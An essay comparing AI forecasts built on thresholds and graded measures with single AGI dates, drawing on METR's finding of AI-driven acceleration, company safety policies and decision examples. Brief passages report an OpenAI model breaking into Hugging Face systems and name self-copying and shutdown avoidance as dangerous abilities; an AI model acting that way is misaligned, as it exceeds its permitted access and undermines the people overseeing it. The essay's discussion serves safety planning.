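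If a system completes each step of a task independently with probability p, it has even odds of finishing a task of ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score but lets the system handle a task about ten times as long. A benchmark with a maximum of 100% is nearly saturated by then, so its scores barely rise while the length of task the system can finish grows fastest.

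Time horizons partly avoid this problem because METR scores whole tasks instead of steps. They can also be used to check the formula. If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a twelfth. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the formula gives a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 30%. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually than the formula predicts as tasks get longer, and they probably also rise more gradually as systems improve.

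One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Another is that a system can notice and correct its mistakes. If it gets 95% of steps right at first and fixes four out of five errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right, and its success rate on the 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%. A test that scores only first attempts at single steps would not measure this improvement.

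### The work left for people

Now suppose AI takes over a share s of the working time in a project. If the automated work takes no time, and people still have to do the rest in sequence at their old speed, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel processors in 1967. Automating 80% of the work makes the project five times as fast. Going from 95% to 99% also makes it five times as fast, although the share rises by only 4 points.

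But AI takes some time, and that changes the result a lot. The last column of the table assumes AI needs a tenth of the time a person would.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI takes a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

With that delay, the speed-up levels off near tenfold. AI research has delays like this because an experiment that needs a week of computing takes a week no matter who designed it.

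The result also depends on what counts as automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much of its research AI does. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated each type on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works alone).

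In August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. It led 26%, up from less than 1% in February. A forecaster who tracked only fully autonomous work would have seen zero in both months.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by human working time, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If the 26% of work that AI leads took people no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

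A large change in one part of the job can also be misleading. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose.

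### Averages over uneven abilities

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These averages cover very different kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% may include tasks that agents finished with help.

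Suppose a project needs one monitoring task, which agents complete 79% of the time, and one code-writing task, which they complete 25% of the time. The average success rate is 52%, but if the two outcomes are independent, agents finish the whole project only 20% of the time. If the average rises to 62.5% because monitoring improves to 100%, they finish the project 25% of the time. If it rises by the same amount because code-writing improves to 46%, they finish it 36% of the time.

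The average can also rise when no ability has improved. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were code, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If researchers then noticed that agents were good at monitoring and made it three-fifths of the tasks, the rate would rise to 57%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so this could explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%.

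AI revenue is a real example of the same effect. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth sped up even if neither company's growth did. If two companies grow steadily at 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and the faster one starts with a fifth of the revenue, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

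Some important changes wouldn't show up in a success rate. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgment, which was also weak on METR's November tasks. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

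### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers were debating sudden jumps in ability well before AI could do tasks this long. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at that size.

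Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If all five digits of an answer must be right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-step job.

GPT-3's improvement looked gradual when Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far each of its answers was from the correct one. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules. They could make image-recognition models seem to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough score.

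A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, though. For anyone who needs the right answer, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one and its jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is most useful for anticipating that jump, by tracking a more gradual measure that improves before the all-or-nothing score does.

Researchers have sometimes predicted a model's performance from smaller models. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models attempt each problem enough times to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. They predicted a larger model's score on code generation almost exactly.

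Some jumps remain even under gradual measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when answers were scored with the gradual Brier score instead of being counted as right or wrong.

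*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that giving weaker models extra training on a task could reveal that a jump was coming. In some cases the method predicted the abilities of models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a company increases its training compute fourfold each year, that gives about a year's warning.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

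Many forecasters worry about the threshold at which AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. In its November 5 assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic had reached something like it. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with checkable answers. The table's figures come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), except the one for the calculation that includes other companies' models, which Lorica reports.

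| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently.

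The estimate of 1.9 could be too high, because Anthropic's models may have become unusually good at the benchmarks in the index, or the company may have been progressing slowly before. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

Anthropic's redactions make it hard to say more, and METR had trouble describing some of them without revealing what they covered. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

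People who could see only public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old AECI trend. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above the trend. Mowshowitz says that the public models fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails when internal models are included.

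### How much faster would researchers have to work?

A doubling of overall progress might conceal a much larger change inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally account for a share a of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become g times as fast, algorithms must improve

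m = (g − (1 − a)) ÷ a

times as fast. If g is 2 and a is between a half and two-thirds, m is between 2.5 and 3, the range Cotra gives.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments. If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by a factor of m² for discovery to speed up by a factor of m. Cotra uses 2 to 3 for m, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it, and gets 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

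Because m is squared, any uncertainty in METR's estimate becomes a larger uncertainty about the labour required. METR wouldn't be surprised by a pace of either 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, the slower pace requires labour to be 2.6 times as fast, and the faster one requires it to be 25 times as fast.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report, since their answers in informal polls went as high as 12. METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers. Anthropic's automation figures are also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no human time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast.

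A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller effect there. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents do the work of ten without them, so each person does about 1.7 times as much. The companies and questions differed, but a gap this large suggests that nobody has a good measure of how much faster researchers now work.

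### A forecast of less than 4%

The AI Futures Project had published its latest forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of exactly that size. Attributing 80% of the extra progress on AECI to AI gives nearly the same number:

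1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If we treat this as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the forecast's log score is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

Other well-informed people also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

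Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts within days. Their main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

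They used several methods, including extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
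| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February 2027 date needs particular caution. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 of the model's runs reach the required speed-up, and the forecast is based only on those. If the model has the wrong structure, those runs could be wrong about 2027 even though they match November 2026. The date also moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

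Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They warned that they had written the post quickly. The size of the mistake depends on METR being right. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, with the same 80% due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24-fold, within the range Greenblatt expected.

### Can forecasters mark the threshold in advance?

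Forecasters can ask a separate question about any threshold on a graded scale. If a system becomes useful at 99% reliability per step, they can predict when AI will reach 99%. They can also choose a scale that is closer to what they care about. Suppose the share of work that people still do falls from 20% to 10%, then to 5% and 2.5%. Progress seems to slow on a chart of the automated share, but under Amdahl's law the speed-up doubles each time the remaining share halves, from 5 to 40. A chart that counts these halvings shows steady progress.

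For compounding errors and leftover human work, much of the problem comes from a poor choice of scale. Uneven abilities need separate forecasts, or a forecast of how often AI finishes the whole project. For anyone who thought one kind of coding was holding research back, OpenAI's 25% for that kind was more informative than its 46%.

Forecasters still have to choose the right threshold. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anyone who followed that report's reasoning and watched for full automation would have seen 0% in August, two months before METR judged that progress had roughly doubled.

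A threshold can also make a small uncertainty look like a real disagreement. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress due to AI is an important threshold, and in August the company said publicly that it hadn't reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thought it already had. The main estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the published data can't show which of them is right.

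Some thresholds could come at almost any score on a scale of ability. One is the point where AI's help with research begins to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, so that each doubling of AI's ability starts to take less time than the one before. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first three take 2.7 times as long as the first alone. If each takes 10% more, they take 3.3 times as long. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. But ten doublings take 6.5 times as long as the first in the first case and 15.9 times as long in the second.

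### Would an AGI date have given more warning?

The Metaculus median date for general AI moved 31 months earlier during the year in which Anthropic's progress sped up. That shift doesn't show whether forecasters had become more optimistic about research, conversation or a robot's ability to build the model car required by the question. The date alone would have given a reader no reason to ask how fast Anthropic's researchers were working.

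A date also leaves out what happens before AGI. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected general agreement by 2050 that AGI exists, and that forecast is compatible with AI doubling the pace of research in 2026. An expert could give that answer because they expected AI research to speed up early and ordinary jobs to change slowly, or because they expected both to be slow. METR's assessment would surprise only the expert who expected both to be slow.

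The best argument for dates is that some people who forecast very early dates were worried about this kind of acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the present speed-up from AI is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Their scenario was closer to METR's estimate of the speed-up than their August 2026 model was. But the scenario could serve as a warning because it described how much AI would speed up research at each stage. Readers given only the year 2027 wouldn't have known what to look for in 2026.

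Public graded measures gave some warning too. Epoch AI had reported its evidence of acceleration in April, after testing which of several curves best predicted data not used to fit them. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and not to AI doing research. A reader would therefore have known that progress was speeding up, but not that AI might start to speed up its own development.

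The AI Futures Model didn't give much warning either, but its forecast of the speed-up was specific enough for METR's estimate to count against it within three months. If Kokotajlo had published only his 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, that forecast could have gone unresolved until the end of 2028.

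## Which kind of forecast is more useful for decisions?

A warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. Suppose an AI company could build a safeguard against one dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The safeguard takes 12 months to build and costs 10, in whatever unit you like. If the ability arrives within those 12 months and the company hasn't started work, it loses 100. If it has started, assume it can rush out enough of the safeguard to avoid the loss. When p is the probability that the ability arrives within the year, building saves 100p on average, so it is worth the cost if

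100p > 10

which means p has to be above 10%. More generally, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss. The forecast needn't be very precise, because the company should do the same thing at 30% as at 60%.

A median AGI date doesn't determine p. Suppose two forecasters in December 2026 both give December 2032 as their median. One thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so that chance is 1 − 2^(−1/6), or 10.9%. The other's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, which gives only a 0.6% chance of AGI within the next year. If the dangerous ability arrived exactly when AGI did, only the first forecast would justify the safeguard.

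The ability could also arrive long before AGI. If every AGI would have it, p is at least the chance of AGI within a year, but it could be far higher. A threshold forecast, such as "a 20% chance that a model will be able to do this by December 2027", gives the company p directly. At 20%, the safeguard saves 20 on average and costs 10.

If a half-built safeguard is useless, starting now instead of a year from now helps only if the ability arrives between 12 and 24 months from now, so the company needs forecasts for both dates. If the ability has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 45% chance by the end of 2028, the chance that it arrives between those dates is 25%, and the company should start now. If the forecasts are 60% and 68%, that chance is only 8%. The danger is greater in the second case, but this safeguard would probably come too late, so the company should look for something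 faster.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

Companies' safety policies already use thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most describe levels of ability at which new protections would be needed, and that eight include conditions for halting development. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

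| Company and level | What the company should do when a model reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | apply security controls during development and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | apply safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what they must be |
| Anthropic, automated research and development | carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test its models' alignment |
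| Google, Critical Capability Level | protect the model's weights and assess the remaining risk before external release (for AI research abilities, also before high-risk internal use) |

None of these rules requires anyone to decide whether AGI exists, though Anthropic's threshold comes closest. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automated research and likely to lead to more acceleration. Because an expected doubling is enough, the rule includes a forecast.

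Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not by 18. A forecaster who misread the definition could predict effective compute perfectly and still be wrong about whether the company had reached its threshold.

Google sets "alert thresholds" in its tests to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The amount of warning depends on the rate of progress. If the alert threshold were 6 points below the critical level on an index that rises 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic's internal index used to, Google would have a little over five months' warning. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, it would have less than three. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds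 if its safety buffer becomes too small, so it has to track the rate of progress as well as the current level.

Short warning of a new AI capability can disrupt a developer's work, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Another of its models had recently broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made the security work more urgent.

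OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the consequences eleven days later. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI could presumably have avoided some of the delay by building more secure research environments a year earlier. An AGI date would have given it little reason to, since even in October 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was four years away.

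A company can also change what it promises to do at a threshold before any model reaches it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The recommendations now include security strong enough to keep out state-backed attackers. A government deciding whether to rely on such a policy therefore needs to predict both when the company will reach a threshold and what it will do then.

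### Laws and waiting periods

GovAI says policies like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. But a legal duty can depend on something easier to measure than AI capability. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, so a company that wants to know when it will have to comply needs a forecast of its revenue.

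*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a waiting period triggered by a model's capabilities. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models' abilities. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Someone would have to judge how much better the model was than its predecessors, but not whether it was AGI.

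Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Forecasts of several milestones let us compare these measures. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept following it.

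Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay holds back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. That estimate is probably a little low, and the delay could still be worthwhile for the extra security. A single AGI date would not show that the same delay pushes back one milestone about twice as much as the other.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level, which assumes a threshold. But some people think waiting for a dangerous level is a mistake. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against planning to slow down only when AI is close to that level, because slowing down may be harder than expected. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic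 is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

On this view, neither kind of forecast matters much. If the loss in the safeguard example were 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, so people who put the danger at 8% and at 20% should both act immediately. Amodei rejects a general pause because it might let authoritarian states build AI first and AI could bring great benefits. For someone who thinks delay is that harmful, the difference between a threshold six months away and one three years away matters much more.

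### When an AGI date is the right number

Some choices depend on AI in general more than on any one ability. Suppose a student can start work now, or train for six years and then be twice as productive. For simplicity, suppose also that the student's work will be worth nothing once AGI arrives, T years from now. Starting now produces T years' worth of work at the student's current productivity, while training first produces 2(T − 6) years' worth. A student who knew T would train only if T was more than 12 years.

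Nobody knows T, the number of years until AGI, and this uncertainty changes the answer. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a student who finishes the six years of training before AGI can then expect as many working years as someone who starts work today. Because training doubles yearly output, the expected output from training is 2 × P(T > 6) times the expected output from starting now. Training is therefore better if P(T > 6) is more than one half, which means the median AGI date is more than six years away. The median date, which did not help with the safeguard decision, is what the student needs, and a forecast of next year's benchmark scores would be almost useless.

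The career advice organization 80,000 Hours reviews AGI dates for people facing choices like this. Its *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus median in February 2026 was 2033, about seven years away, so the student in the example should have trained. By October the median was November 2030, so the same student should have started work instead.

That is a lot to base on one median, especially when 80,000 Hours considers its definition of AGI too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too loose, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. The review compares five groups of forecasters, whose dates for a 25% chance of AGI range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the XPT's superforecasters. It finds none of the groups especially reliable, and concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility. That might still be enough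 to put someone off a plan that makes sense only if AGI is decades away.

A foundation setting up an institute that will take ten years to mature can't list every ability that will matter to the institute's work, let alone get a forecast for each. A single date for AGI is easy to remember and repeat, and it can stand for hundreds of abilities if they arrive close together.

To see how close together abilities must arrive for a single date to be useful, suppose each one arrives at T + D, where T is a date shared by all of them and D is a gap specific to that ability. If T and D are independent, with standard deviations of eight years and one year, T accounts for about 98% of the variance in when the ability arrives. If both standard deviations are eight years, T accounts for only half. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development and then nearly everything else within a year or two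 loses little by giving one date.

So far, AI abilities have arrived further apart than that. AI can solve extremely hard mathematics problems, but none of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee. Later abilities could still arrive close together if AI automates AI research first, as Kokotajlo expects.

### Which results would change a forecast?

A graded question isn't necessarily useful either. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* argues that forecasts are most valuable when commissioned for a specific decision, and that AI forecasts rarely have been. For example, Metaculus' tournament on AI progress asked how many natural language processing papers researchers would post between 2021 and 2030, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have acted differently depending on the answer.

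One way to find better questions is to ask forecasters which results would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters.

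They then gave their probabilities again, assuming that AI had achieved certain results. If AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This closes most of the gap between the groups, nearly all of it because the superforecasters changed their estimates.

RE-Bench's problems take people about a day. AI beating people on them would have changed little, because many participants already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. One participant expected companies to train for the test, perhaps unintentionally. Another thought it didn't capture the originality and open-ended planning that would speed up research.

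Suppose a forecaster thinks a result has probability q, and would give acceleration a probability of a if the result happened and b if it didn't. The present forecast must be the average of the two, qa + (1 − q)b. The expected squared change in the forecast is then

q(1 − q)(a − b)²

which is also the average improvement in Brier score that the forecaster can expect from learning the answer. A question is therefore most informative when its answer is uncertain and the two answers imply very different things. In the table, the forecaster starts at the superforecasters' 8%. The 18% also comes from the pilot, but the other inputs are only illustrative.

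| Result | Chance of the result (q) | Acceleration if it happens (a) | Acceleration if it doesn't (b) | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats people on RE-Bench | 90% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0.0002 |
| AI beats people at month-long projects | 30% | 18% | 3.7% | 0.0043 |

With these numbers, the question about month-long projects is about 19 times as informative. Suppose the safeguard protects against a loss from this acceleration, and the answer will arrive while there is still time to build. At 8%, the forecaster wouldn't build, because the break-even is 10%. RE-Bench can only move the forecast to 8.5% or 3.5%, so its result wouldn't change the decision and is worth nothing here. Success on month-long projects would raise the forecast to 18%, and building would then gain 18 − 10 = 8. That happens 30% of the time, so the answer is worth up to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

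An expert who starts at 20% and would move to 20.5% after a success should build the safeguard now. With the same 30% chance of success, failure would lower the forecast only to 19.8%. Neither result would change the decision, so the question that was worth 2.4 to the superforecaster is worth nothing to the expert.

The study had only 18 participants, and METR calls its results suggestive. Some individual forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including global energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. So the two groups could agree on the probability of acceleration and still disagree about the safeguard,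 because they disagree about how large the loss would be.

There is now little time left for the event, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. If effective compute grows at twice its 2018–2024 pace in 2027, it will have to grow at four times that pace in 2028 for the event to happen.

Larger disagreements are harder to settle with short-term questions. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the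 gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

Progress in many other AI capabilities didn't seem likely to change their minds much. For decisions about catastrophic risk, this is a reason to forecast specific dangerous abilities instead of a general score.

### Writing a combined question

A graded question can become obsolete quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. As a reader pointed out below the post, the test had only 15 problems, so the model reached the 2030 forecast by solving five.

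A question with several levels would have stayed useful for longer, provided most forecasters thought the highest level unlikely. Someone would also need to settle unclear cases. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted one policy expert who thought OpenAI should explain itself if the attack didn't count as Critical. Another suggested that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. For self-improvement, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

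Here is a question that tries to deal with these problems:

> How long an AI research project, measured in human expert time, will the best AI system be able to complete without help at least 80% of the time by December 31, 2027? Forecasters give a probability for each of four levels: at least 8, 40, 167 and 500 hours. METR's highest 80% time horizon on its TH2 tasks, as of January 31, 2028, settles a level if its whole 95% interval is on one side of that level. If it isn't, for example because the tasks are too easy or too few, the same rule applies to a public report by an outside assessor working inside Anthropic or OpenAI, and then to a published test by Epoch AI. If no source can settle a level, the Forecasting Research Institute decides by March 31, 2028, and publishes its reasons. It may annul a level if the evidence is too weak.

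The 167-hour level is a working month, the project length that shifted the superforecasters' views in the pilot. The rule about intervals handles saturation separately for each level. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If an 80% horizon had the same interval, the 8-hour level would count as reached and the two highest levels as not reached. Only the 40-hour level would need another source, because it falls inside the interval.

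Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 90%, 60%, 20% and 5% chance of reaching the four levels, and AI reaches the 40-hour level but not the 167-hour level. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.0025, and their average is about 0.05. A company that needs a safeguard before AI can do month-long projects can use the 20% forecast for the 167-hour level directly, whatever the company thinks about AGI.

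All this takes more work than asking for a year. Sempere warns that bundles of overlapping questions cost more and can be dull to forecast. The four answers are also closely related, so they are a much weaker test of a forecaster's skill than four unrelated questions would be. The Forecasting Research Institute would have to agree to its role in advance, and someone would have to pay it. A review that took three people two weeks would require 240 hours of work to settle perhaps a single level, possibly from evidence a company had heavily redacted.

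The question also covers only one kind of ability. A company planning separate safeguards for biology and cybersecurity would need a set of levels for each, with its own sources. And most people would find "AGI by 2033" easier to remember than four probabilities and three paragraphs of rules.

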